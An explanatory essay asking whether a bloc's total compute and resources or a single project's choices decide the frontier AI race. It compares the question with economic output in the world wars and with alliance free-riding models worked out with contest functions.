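# Do Pooled Resources or Individual Strategies Decide the Race in Frontier AI?

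## What is being asked, and the quantities involved

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Each is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose parameters a developer adjusts over weeks or months of computation until it can write text, produce computer code or work through a problem. A frontier model is a general-purpose model currently at or near the top of the field, and few organisations can build one. Johannes Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, finds that every model competing for top performance belongs to an American or Chinese company, apart from one by France's Mistral AI. The capability race is the competition among these companies, and among the governments that back or restrain them, to be first or furthest ahead in what AI systems can do.

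Some people think the group of countries with the most chips, researchers and data will end up ahead in frontier AI, and that the decisions of particular firms matter little. Others think a single well-run project can outdo rivals with far more resources.

Much of the argument is about compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. Because the chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The other standard inputs are data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that policymakers concentrate on compute because they can detect it, deny it to others and count it. Because compute is easy to count, most published comparisons of national strength in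 AI measure compute, even though skill may matter as much. Skill is also scarce. Späth cites estimates that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build and advance frontier models.

A bloc is a group of states, with the firms based in them, whose resources are counted together. Its aggregate resources are everything it holds that could go into AI, even if it isn't used for one purpose. Raw totals can overstate what could go into AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which commentators often list among its advantages in AI, but Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that industry consumes almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power without advanced chips yields little useful compute. A bloc also doesn't act as a single body. Späth reports that private companies held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity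 in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, so "American compute" is mostly the sum of what competing firms hold. A bloc's leading project is the firm or programme with its most capable model.

### Which race

Donald Trump said in July 2025 that "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised that it would win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) objected that the contest had no clear prize or finish line. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman makes the same objection by comparing AI to cars. If the leading developers are raising a top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, he argues, the gain matters to racing drivers, and in AI to cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, but everyone else can get by with much less.

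Others accept the word "race" but disagree about how many there are. Späth describes two. In the first, the United States and China compete for the frontier itself, where coming second is a real and compounding loss. In the second, all other states compete over the terms on which they depend on those two, and they can do most of what they want with models that someone else built. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races between the United States and China: races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the global technology ecosystem, plus a "race to the bottom". The paper gives the United States a narrow lead in the first and considers the US position in the other four far more precarious.

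These are good objections to any claim that the best model brings victory in general, but they matter less to the narrower question of what puts a developer in front. A race can have a leader on a given date without having a finish line, and Furman himself allows that in some fields only the best will do. From here on, "the race" means the race to innovate, which is the capability race. How well a country spreads AI through its offices, factories and armed forces is a separate question, and a country could lead in that while trailing at the frontier.

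### Who leads, by how much, and how carefully

Even within the capability race, "what drives it?" runs together three questions, and they need not have the same answer.

The first question is who leads, and the second is by how much. The lead can be measured in test scores or in time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lead in time is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. By that measure, Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a leader gains 10 points a month and is 60 points ahead, its lead is six months. If both sides then speed up to 30 points a month, but the leader does so slightly earlier and widens the gap to 90 points, its lead in time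 shrinks to three months once both have kept up the new pace for a few months.

A theory can answer one of these questions well and the other badly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75% and China's at 15%. Those shares fit the fact that American models lead, but they are not enough on their own to predict whether the lead will be six months or six years.

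The third question is how fast everyone moves and how many precautions they take. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds that American firms can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. On this view a lead is a budget of time, which its owner may spend on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness put the same thought in numbers in 2024: a two-year lead would leave room to slow down at a critical moment, and a two-month lead would leave no margin at all. The reasoning has an odd consequence, which Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* spells out. Faster American development now could mean less racing overall, since a larger lead lets the United States go more slowly later. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual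 work.)

But even a correct account of who leads is not enough to predict how the leader will behave, because a leader does not have to use its lead to be more cautious. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from the policies on offer that the working answer is "the larger, the better". If she is right, the third question depends at least as much on what people fear about their rivals as on the measured gap. People also disagree about how much of its lead a country would lose by being cautious. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that slowing down would shrink the United States' lead less than many people expect, partly because Chinese developers would have less new American work to learn from.

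### A coalition of states or a single project

A 2019 exchange on an internet forum sets out the disagreement about resources unusually clearly. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might come to dominate the world even if AI developed over years rather than overnight. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological or other superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. In the comments, Kokotajlo asked whether, if progress were just a matter of compute, one project wouldn't have more of it than the others and pull ahead for as long as its money lasted.

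Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a project with more compute than *all* the others combined would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending. At that point, he wrote, one is talking about a "coalition of states" rather than a project. He agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily", in a passage that Kokotajlo later quoted in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant more compute than any *other single* project. He believed DeepMind already had the largest compute budget of any AI project, and that budget was a tiny fraction of the world's total.

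The two men were using different standards. A project must beat each rival individually to have the best model, but to dominate the world it must beat everyone else together, or at least everyone who might combine against it. Winning the capability race requires only the best model, which makes the single-actor view easier to defend unless the rivals pool their resources.

Christiano's case for totals rests on ordinary economics. A firm that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the income from selling them, while its competitors sell theirs, reinvest the proceeds and trade with one another. Eventually the firm has fewer ideas and less compute than they do. He also argues that if scale were valuable enough for one project to overwhelm the rest, investors should have noticed and moved far more money into AI already, so a small project winning on scale would imply an enormous mistake by the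 market. Kokotajlo was not sure whether his own view implied such a mistake. He replied to the first argument that a firm that keeps its inventions to itself falls behind only in the long run. Investors and rich parent companies can fund an unprofitable project for years, as DeepMind's parent had done at a heavy loss, and a few years might be all a leader needs.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes the argument from totals further. Suppose that after AGI an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, because output buys more AI labour and AI labour produces more output. Output then follows

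Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size and k a constant. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1. By the time the smaller has grown by two-thirds, the larger has grown fivefold, and the ratio between them has gone from 2:1 to 6:1. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates it would have stayed at 2:1. Once countries trade, however, the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three-quarters if those traded among themselves, whereas the United States and its allies together already exceed half. This is the strongest form of the claim that only a coalition will do.

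A bloc with more than half of world output pulls away only if it makes a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading, because followers can copy what the leader has discovered. Forethought doubts that the United States is now coordinated enough, since American firms would compete to sell abroad what they would need to withhold.

The Oxford Martin blueprint argues that mid-sized economies should pool resources because they probably face insurmountable barriers to building frontier models alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in one joint public-private project.

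The best argument that a single actor could pull ahead is based on speed. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of progress at the old rate, and imitators working at human speed would catch up too late to matter. Even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Forethought replied that the followers would also have AI and could use it for copying.

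A single firm might manage the same, though it would have to grow very quickly. Forethought imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots. If these doubled every month for nine months, they would be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Forethought's own estimate of the doubling time just after AGI was about a year, although in a later note in the essay it treats faster growth as more plausible. It considers the outcome unlikely but plausible, and counts it as a clear advantage that a company is easier to coordinate than a country. Kokotajlo adds that a company need not outproduce a government if it can capture one, for instance by lobbying with the help of advanced AI.

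Kokotajlo qualified both of his arguments. In the review of his own post, he withdrew his original reasoning because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the front-runner finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public work, general progress moves its rivals forward almost as quickly, and its lead in time shrinks. He thought that a single corporation with about 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably still be in a position to win. In the later comments, he considered Israel with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's compute, against an American total more than ten times as large, but broke off mid-sentence to concede that the United States would catch up quickly with that much compute. He kept the example only by stipulating that the Americans would need the full six months. So even a committed defender of the single-actor view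 accepts that a large enough disadvantage in resources can outweigh a head start. The remaining dispute is over how large a disadvantage good choices can overcome.

### A way of keeping accounts

It helps to write the quantities down as a product:

effective resources of the leading project = R × s × e

R is the bloc's total resources, s (concentration) is the share of R that the leading project can use, and e (conversion) is how much capability the project gets from each unit of resources. In practice R is mostly compute, because compute can be summed in H100-equivalents and researchers can't be summed in a similar way. Better people, data and methods are therefore counted in e. The numbers below are invented.

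| | R | s | e | R × s × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| Bloc B | 40 | 0.3 | 1 | 12 |
| Bloc B, after its firms pool their compute | 40 | 0.6 | 1 | 24 |
| Bloc B, with better methods instead | 40 | 0.3 | 2 | 24 |

Bloc B starts well behind but can overtake by either route without acquiring more chips. On the aggregate view, real differences in R are too large for any likely difference in s or e to reverse; on the single-actor view, s and e vary enough to do so. With American compute at five times the Chinese total, a Chinese project draws level only if its s × e is five times that of the American leader. Concentration alone can supply a limited part of this, because s cannot exceed 1. A project that already uses a quarter of its bloc's compute gains at most a factor of four from a complete merger, whereas improvements in conversion have no such ceiling. *Situational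 Awareness* guessed that the algorithmic advantage of Western laboratories might within a few years equal a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times bigger, which would outweigh most differences in R. It also expected China to be able to steal that advantage.

The product is only a bookkeeping device, and no one has estimated its terms as a formula for winning. The terms also affect one another. A project known to be ahead attracts money and talent, which raises s and eventually R, and a follower's e depends on how much of the leader's work it can copy. Doubling the product also does not make a model twice as good, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A large ratio between two blocs may therefore produce only a modest gap between their models.

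## Total economic resources and the outcome of great-power wars

Wars provide the longest record for testing the idea that total resources decide the outcome. The best-known version of this idea is in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), by the British historian Paul Kennedy, which follows the leading states from about 1500. Kennedy argued that the side with the larger productive base repeatedly won long wars between coalitions, because it could keep replacing soldiers, ships and money after the other side had run short. Under his thesis, poorer states can still win battles and short campaigns. He also warned that rich states that spend too much on their armed forces eventually weaken the economies that pay for them.

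### Output and victory in the two world wars

In *The economics of World War II*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) compared the gross domestic product (GDP) of the great powers on each side, year by year. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and it sets an upper limit on what the country can supply to a war. The amounts below are in billions of dollars at 1990 prices.

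| | Allied GDP | Axis GDP | Allies to Axis | Soviet Union to Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,629 | 686 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 1,721 | 747 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 1,757 | 835 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 1,798 | 911 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 1,862 | 903 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2,064 | 895 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 2,325 | 748 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 2,342 | 466 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

These are corrected figures. The table in the printed book had a spreadsheet error in the Soviet numbers, as Harrison notes on his data web page, *Economics of WW2*.

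Harrison divides the war in two at about the start of 1942. Before then, Germany and Japan beat richer enemies through surprise, speed and better fighting units. After that, it became a war of attrition. Both sides lost men and machines at a rising rate, and the Allies could replace more of theirs. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies built about 184,000 tanks to the Axis powers' 40,000, and 300,000 combat aircraft to 115,000. The Allies relied on numbers because they knew they could not make better soldiers than the Germans or Japanese.

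The table's steady two-to-one ratio depends on counting the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies from 1938, though neither fought Germany before 1941. Britain and France alone had only 0.7 times the combined output of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan in 1938. In early 1941, after France had surrendered and its output had come under German control, Britain's home economy was about half the size of the opposing economies in Europe. Most of the Allied advantage came from the United States' entry into the war. Without the United States, the 1942 ratio falls from 2.1 to 0.7.

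*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) extends the comparison to the First World War. The Allies of November 1914, with their empires, had 2.9 times the prewar output of Germany and its partners, and by November 1918 the ratio was 4.6. Among the great powers alone, it rose from 1.8 to 2.5, because the United States had joined and Russia had dropped out.

The later paper also finds that a country's ability to turn output into military force depends on income per head as well as size. In a poor country most people farm, and war disrupts trade between farms and towns. The army takes young men and horses off the land. Factories switch to weapons, which leaves farmers with little to buy, so they keep their food. Prices in the towns soar, the government tries to hold them down, and farmers sell even less. Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany all suffered from this in the First World War. Their peasant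 farms counted towards GDP, but the state could not get the produce to where it needed it, so total GDP overstated the resources available, as with China's electricity.

Harrison supports the argument with regressions on national records from both wars. Across 20 of these records, prewar income per head, with an allowance for which war it was, accounts for about three-fifths of the variation in how much output grew or shrank. But richer countries also tended to be farther from the fighting, and once Harrison adds distance to the regression, income no longer has a statistically significant effect on output. It still has an effect on how fast governments shifted spending to the war and how many men they put in uniform. All of these regressions explain how well countries mobilised, and Harrison has only two wars as evidence that mobilisation led to victory.

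The Soviet Union is the major exception. Its output was only 0.7 times Germany's in 1942 and 1943, when the Red Army turned the war in the east. In 1942 it put 61% of its output into the war, against about 63% for Germany, so the Soviet effort was very roughly two-thirds the size of the German one. Yet it built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year to Germany's 6,200, and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. The comparison somewhat overstates Soviet industrial performance, because Germany was also building submarines and fighting Britain, and the Soviet Union had Allied aid. Even so, the mobilised share of output, which corresponds to s in the notation R × s × e, was almost equal on the two sides, so the Soviet Union had to make up most of its shortfall in R through e. Harrison gives much of the credit to a brutal system of collective farms, which let Stalin feed soldiers and war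 workers first and leave the peasants with what remained.

The resource gap also determines how much a country's choices can matter. Italy devoted about 20% of its output to the war and Japan eventually more than 70%, but Harrison considers the difference irrelevant because both economies were so much smaller than those of Britain and the United States. Mobilisation was crucial on the eastern front, where he writes that Germany would have won if it had mobilised 60% of its output and the Soviet Union only 30%.

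### Two measures of national power

Political scientists who compare hundreds of conflicts need one number for each state's capability, and the standard choice is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). A state's CINC score is the average of its shares of the world total in six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state with a tenth of the world total in each scores 0.10.

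The political scientist Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, objects that population, GDP and other gross indicators are misleading. People and industries use up resources as well as supplying them, and only what remains is available for competing with other states. His preferred method, which ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* compares with a balance sheet, subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets. As a simpler index he multiplies GDP by GDP per head, following a suggestion that Strategic Studies Quarterly credits to the historian Paul Bairoch. GDP per head stands in, roughly, for efficiency. Written out, the index is

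GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population.

If two countries have equal output, the one with a quarter of the people scores four times as high on the index. China and Japan in 1938, a year after Japan attacked China, show how far the index can differ from a gross total. The table uses Harrison's figures, without Japan's colonies or Manchuria, and its last row gives the index in thousands.

| | China | Japan |
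|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 411.7 | 71.9 |
| GDP ($ billions, 1990 prices) | 320.5 | 169.4 |
| GDP per head ($) | 778 | 2,356 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 249 | 399 |

China had almost twice Japan's output and nearly six times its population, which CINC weights heavily. Beckley's index instead rates Japan as 1.6 times as strong as China. During the war, the Chinese economy collapsed and Japan occupied a large part of the country, as the index would suggest. But China was too big to conquer whole, and Japan could not exploit the poor and rebellious territory it held. Beckley's index is thus a good guide to which side had the upper hand, while China's greater total resources help explain why Japan did not win. Britain had earlier prevailed over China even though China had the world's largest GDP and armed forces until the 1890s, according to a passage by Beckley quoted in National Review.

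The formula gives odd results for blocs. Britain alone scores about 1,700 in 1938 on the table's scale. If Britain and its colonies are counted as one country, output doubles but the score falls to about 645, because the colonies had so many poor inhabitants. Harrison agrees that low-income colonies added little to a great power's strength, but it is hard to believe that they made Britain more than 60% weaker. Adding up the members' separate scores would be a better way to measure a coalition. The index also puts Germany ahead of the Soviet Union by 2.3 to 1 in 1938, although Germany eventually lost to the Soviet Union and its allies.

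Beckley's evidence includes a table that uses the index to predict the outcomes of wars and disputes from 1816 to 2010. In *why would gdp x gdp per capita be used as a measurement*, a forum user who had read Beckley's work asked why anyone would in effect square GDP. The user guessed that richer countries get more military value from each dollar of output because less of it goes on subsistence. This is plausible and matches Harrison's account of peasant farming. The breadth of the sample is an advantage for a general measure of power, but it is less helpful for Kennedy's thesis, which concerns long wars between coalitions, because such wars make up only a small part of the sample.

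### Economies, societies and allies

In *War and Power* (2025), Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy at the University of St Andrews, argues that economic and technological strength underlies everything else. In his view, a state needs to be able to make the most advanced equipment in large amounts, replace it and pay for it. He thinks a battle reveals the condition of the powers fighting it and does not decide the war, and that people usually get this backwards.

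But O'Brien also argues that leaders, society and political structure shape how a state turns its economy into armed forces and alliances. Japan and Germany after 1945 had great economic and technological strength without being great military powers. In the Second World War, for example, Franklin Roosevelt wanted to use American power against Hitler from 1940 at the latest, but he could not take the country fully into the war until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Hitler declared war on the United States. The American entry, which raised the Allied ratio from 0.7 to above 2, therefore depended on Japanese and German decisions.

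*War and Power* gives weaker support to the view that total resources decide wars than it first appears to. O'Brien criticises the political theorist Hans Morgenthau for listing so many sources of national power that nobody can use the list to compare two states. O'Brien's own list is shorter, but he accepts that it will not give a single answer about who is stronger or who would win. The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises*, a review of the book, points out that this is at odds with the book's subtitle, *Who Wins Wars—and Why*. The book makes a good case that a state cannot sustain a long war without a strong economy, but it does not estimate how often the state with the stronger economy wins.

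O'Brien also writes that coalitions win almost all wars. The statistical literature supports a weaker version of this claim, with Morey (2018) citing earlier research showing that coalitions win the majority of the wars they fight. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, 2017) argues that democracies tend to win their wars because they fight alongside larger and more powerful coalitions. Partners bring troops and equipment, and perhaps legitimacy and confidence. Democracies may also give up less by joining coalitions, because victors can share the benefits democracies fight for without leaving each member with less. If this is right, part of democracies' apparent advantage in war comes from the size of their coalitions rather than their political system.

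Adding up partners' resources may still overstate what they contribute. Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay dispute that a coalition is as strong as the sum of its members, according to Poliscidata's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*.

### When the richer side loses

The best-known challenge to predicting wars from material resources is *Military Power* (2004), by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle. He found that the usual measures of material superiority picked the winners of modern wars little better than chance. He argued that these measures leave out how armies use what they have. Since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that troops survive only if they disperse, use cover, advance in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and closely combine infantry, artillery and tanks. Defenders need to spread their positions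 in depth and hold back reserves. An army that has mastered these methods can beat a larger one that hasn't.

Two of Biddle's cases show how much his theory can explain. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines in France with only a modest superiority in numbers and almost no tanks. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with an enormous superiority in tanks and aircraft and failed to break through a deep German defence. Germany still lost both wars. The 1918 breakthrough even helped the Allies, because the danger finally pushed them into a unified command, which Morey credits with ending the war quickly. Biddle's theory is mainly about who takes and holds ground, so it can be correct even if Kennedy is right about who can keep fighting for four years.

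The fall of France in 1940 is harder to reconcile with the argument that total resources decide wars. In 1939 Britain and France together had about 1.2 times the output of Germany and Austria, not counting their colonial empires, the two largest in the world. Germany conquered France within two months of attacking in May 1940. It then added to its own resources by extracting between 30 and 40% of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. By 1942 conquest had brought the Axis close to parity, even though the United States and the Soviet Union were already on the Allied side. Harrison values the territory that each side then controlled at its prewar output, which gives the Allies an advantage of only 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China.

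A campaign can cause a shift in resources as well as reveal one. O'Brien answers that Hitler believed the fall of France had settled the course of European history, yet by the end of 1941 he faced an alliance with a far larger economy than Germany's. This is true, but the argument depends on the alliance having formed.

The United States lost in Vietnam to a far poorer opponent, even though it sent more than half a million troops and won almost every battle. About 1.1 million people died on the communist side and 58,000 on the American, according to The Bulwark. A reasonable defence of the view that total resources decide wars is that the United States committed only part of its strength and gave up when the war no longer seemed worth fighting. But the outcome then depends on how much a side chooses to commit, which GDP does not explain.

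Ukraine is a more mixed case. In early February 2022 Mark Milley, the most senior American general, privately told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion. O'Brien blames such forecasts on a habit of calling Russia a great power and then counting its weapons, without asking whether its economy and institutions could sustain a complicated war. He had warned in January 2022 that an invasion would probably be a disaster for Russia. But Russia's economy was still far larger than Ukraine's, so a forecast based on the two countries' GDP would also have overestimated Russia. Including the GDP of the states that later armed Ukraine would have improved the forecast, but nobody could have predicted from GDP how much those states would send or what restrictions they would attach.

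### Whether totals cause victory

Coalitions may grow because they are winning. If states join the side they expect to win, winning coalitions will be large even if size contributes nothing to victory, so a correlation between size and victory would be weak evidence that size helps. Some states have clearly joined wars this way. Italy entered the Second World War as France was collapsing, and several Latin American countries declared war on Germany in early 1945, when its defeat was already certain.

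In the two world wars, though, the late joiners did not supply most of the advantage. The Soviet Union and the United States entered the Second World War in 1941, when the Axis was near the height of its success, because Germany and Japan had attacked them. The United States joined the First World War in 1917, the year in which Russia began to drop out of it. Expansion by the stronger-looking side drew powerful opponents into the war. The objection is therefore fairly weak for these two cases. It is a more serious problem for studies that pool many conflicts, including any test of Graham and colleagues' idea. Measuring each coalition at the outbreak of war would remove only part of the problem, because some states may have picked the likely winner before the fighting began.

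The larger difficulty is that economic resources take time to affect a war. The aggressors in both world wars planned short campaigns that would end before their enemies' economies could matter, and Harrison thinks this plan was sometimes exactly right. It worked for Japan in China from 1937, and for Germany from the occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1938 until the spring of 1941. It failed at the Battle of the Marne in 1914 and the Battle of Moscow in 1941, after which the richer side had time to mobilise. The United States took years to do so, spending 2% of its national income on the military in 1940, 11% in 1941, 31% in 1942 and 42% in 1943.

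In Harrison's account, the Allies gained this time largely through the military failures of the Axis, together with an unexpected will to resist in London, Moscow and Washington. Economic weakness had not yet stopped Germany or Japan. The rule that the richer side wins long wars therefore excludes some of the evidence that might refute it. If the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1941 and Britain had made peace, historians would have recorded a short war that the poorer side won, and the rule would have stood. A more useful version compares how long the richer side needs to mobilise with how long its rival needs to win. O'Brien applies something like this to a possible war over Taiwan. According to The Bulwark's summary, he thinks the United States might win a short war, while a longer one would increasingly favour China because of its manufacturing.

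Harrison himself doubts that the pattern extends much beyond 1914 to 1945. Before 1914, most economies were too poor and most governments too inefficient to put half of national income into a war. After 1945, nuclear weapons let even small rich countries and large poor ones buy devastating force for a few billion dollars. This one technology may thus have weakened the link between the size of a country's economy and the force it can threaten.

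### From wars to the capability race

Duration is the factor that applies most directly to AI. A race that continues for many years gives the larger bloc time to build data centres, train researchers and recover from mistakes. Harrison's Allies could survive bad strategy when their enemies could not, and a developer with a large budget can likewise survive a failed training run. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, as Kokotajlo's argument about fast progress supposes, the decisive period could be too short to mobilise more resources, and only those already in use when it began would matter.

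War also destroys the loser's resources, which the capability race mostly does not do. Soviet output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942 under German attack, and by 1945 the German economy had collapsed. A developer whose model comes second keeps its chips, its staff and the model itself. Larger total resources can put a bloc ahead in AI, but there is less reason than in war to expect its lead to end in the rival's collapse. The nearest wartime parallel to restrictions on chip sales is the naval blockade, which confined Germany and Italy to trade with nearby neutrals. The combined output of those neutrals was little more than half that of the neutral countries open to the Allies.

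Armies copied each other too. Harrison describes how the Germans met superior Soviet tanks in 1941 and had better ones of their own by 1943, which forced Soviet designers to respond. But a country that copied a tank still had to find the steel and labour for every one it built, so imitation did not cancel the Allied advantage in output. By contrast, anyone who obtains a copy of a trained AI model's parameters avoids the whole cost of training it and needs compute only to run it. An advantage in total resources is therefore easier to lose through copying in AI than it was in tank production.

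Allied resources also added up in a way that a bloc's AI resources may not. Soviet tanks in Ukraine and American tanks in Italy wore down the same German army, even though they were under separate commands. Compute held by competing firms does not combine in this way, because winning the race depends on having the best single model.

For this reason the battleship race before 1914 may be a closer comparison than either world war. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every battleship afloat but was obsolete by 1914. The Bulwark, citing O'Brien's book, reports that France and Russia had the second- and third-largest navies in 1900 but could not afford to compete in building the new ships. Only the United States and Germany could compete with Britain, and these three countries had the largest industrial economies. Britain had the largest fleet, even though the United States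 had by far the largest economy of the three.

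## Why a coalition's strength can be less than its members' total

Before 1914 the United States could have afforded more battleships than Britain, but it spent less of its wealth on them. Each government in a coalition makes that kind of choice separately, and has a reason to hold back that a lone state does not. If its partners will arm anyway, it gets much of the benefit without paying. Contributing less to a shared aim because others will contribute is called free riding.

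*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), by the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, is the starting point for much of the later economic work on alliances. It treats an alliance's common purpose as a collective good, as Fang and Ramsay (2010) explain in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*. One member can enjoy such a good without leaving less for the others, although the alliance can exclude outsiders. Nuclear deterrence comes close to this, because missiles that deter an attack on one ally can deter an attack on another at little extra cost. But each government buys defence only as long as the next purchase is worth the money to its own country, ignoring the benefit to its partners, so the alliance as a whole buys too little. The burden should also be uneven, because a large, rich member has enough at stake to buy a lot of defence by itself, after which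 its small partners gain little by adding more.

American spending seems consistent with free riding by allies. The Cato Institute (2023), a think tank critical of American military commitments abroad, calculates that since about 1960 the United States has averaged 36% of allied GDP but more than 61% of allied defence spending. But that gap does not prove free riding. *Free-riding in alliances* points out that larger countries have broader military and strategic interests, so they might spend more even if every ally paid its fair share.

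### Four states against one

Researchers usually study the problem with a contest function, a formula that turns the efforts of rivals into each one's chance of winning. The most common version gives each side a chance equal to its share of total effort. Suppose that four equal states face a fifth of the same size. Each of the four puts in effort x and the fifth puts in y, so the four win with probability

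p = 4x / (4x + y).

Effort x costs a state x²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is x, which rises with effort. Victory is worth V to every state on the winning side.

Write S for total effort, 4x + y. One more unit from any of the four raises their chance by y/S², and one more unit from the fifth raises its own chance by 4x/S². A state keeps adding effort until the gain from the next unit equals its cost. For the fifth state this gives

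y = V × 4x/S².

If the four act as one, they count the benefit to all four of them, which is 4V:

x = 4V × y/S².

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x/y = y/x, so x = y. Each ally works as hard as the enemy does, and the four allies win with probability 4/5, which is their share of the states involved.

If each ally chooses alone, it counts only its own V. The equation becomes x = V × y/S², and the division gives x/y = y/4x, so y = 2x. The enemy now works twice as hard as each ally, and the four allies win with probability 4/6, or 2/3.

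Allies have to divide some prizes, such as territory and export markets. Suppose the four split a prize worth V equally, so each gets V/4. If they act as one, they have the full V at stake, which gives the same equation as in the previous case, so they win with probability 2/3. If each chooses its effort alone, it counts only its own V/4, which leads to y = 4x. The one enemy then matches the four allies' combined effort, and the allies win half the time. The table gives efforts in multiples of √V.

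| | Effort of each ally | Effort of the enemy | Allies' chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prize, one decision | 0.400 | 0.400 | 4/5 |
| Common prize, separate decisions | 0.236 | 0.471 | 2/3 |
| Divided prize, one decision | 0.236 | 0.471 | 2/3 |
| Divided prize, separate decisions | 0.125 | 0.500 | 1/2 |

The same steps work for a coalition of any size n. With a common prize, the coalition's chance of winning is n/(n + 1) if its members act as one and √n/(√n + 1) if they decide separately. Larger coalitions do better in both cases, but the chance approaches 1 more slowly when members decide separately. With a divided prize and separate decisions, the chance is 1/2 for every n, so adding members doesn't raise it.

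These figures depend heavily on how the cost of effort rises. Rising costs help the coalition because it can spread the work over four states. If every unit of effort cost the same, allies who chose separately would win only half the time with a common prize and one time in five with a divided one. The figures also depend on the contest function. If each side's chance depended on the square of its total effort, so that a small advantage counted for more, the two figures for a common prize would be 16/17 and 4/5. The example also assumes that the five states are equally skilled and choose at the same time, that the allies' efforts add up perfectly, and that no state runs out of resources.

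The last assumption probably fits the world wars worst. A state that fears conquest may already be contributing everything it can, and if all five states reach the same limit, the coalition of four again wins with probability 4/5, whether or not its members coordinate. The Soviet Union had little left to hold back in 1942. Free riding should therefore be a bigger problem in peacetime competition, where governments have many other uses for their money. The capability race has so far been a peacetime competition.

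In some versions of the contest, forming an alliance lowers its members' combined chance of winning. *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, by Boudreau and Sanders, starts with three equal parties that each fight for themselves and each win a third of the time. If two of them ally and agree in advance on how to split the prize, they cut their spending so much that they win less often. With constant costs and an equal split, their combined chance falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the party left out gains. Economists call this the alliance formation puzzle, since real states do form alliances. Either states get some benefit from alliances that the simple contest omits, or they have found ways to limit free riding.

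### Estimating effort from real disputes

In *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay try to measure the problem using historical data on how international disputes escalated and ended. They use structural estimation, which means they write down a model of how governments bargain and fight, assume that real governments behaved as in the model, and look for the parameter values that best fit what happened. Adding up each side's capabilities and testing how well the total predicts the winner would not show how much effort each partner made. Partners also take one another into account when choosing their effort, which a simple total ignores.

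*A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, a set of slides by Kenkel and Ramsay (2016), presents what looks like an early version. One side, which may consist of several states, proposes a division of whatever is in dispute. If the other side accepts, the dispute ends. If it refuses, both sides suffer losses from war that vary at random, and every state chooses its own effort. Including the bargaining makes sense because free riding can hurt a coalition even if it never fights. An opponent that expects the coalition's members to shirk in a war has less reason to offer them good terms.

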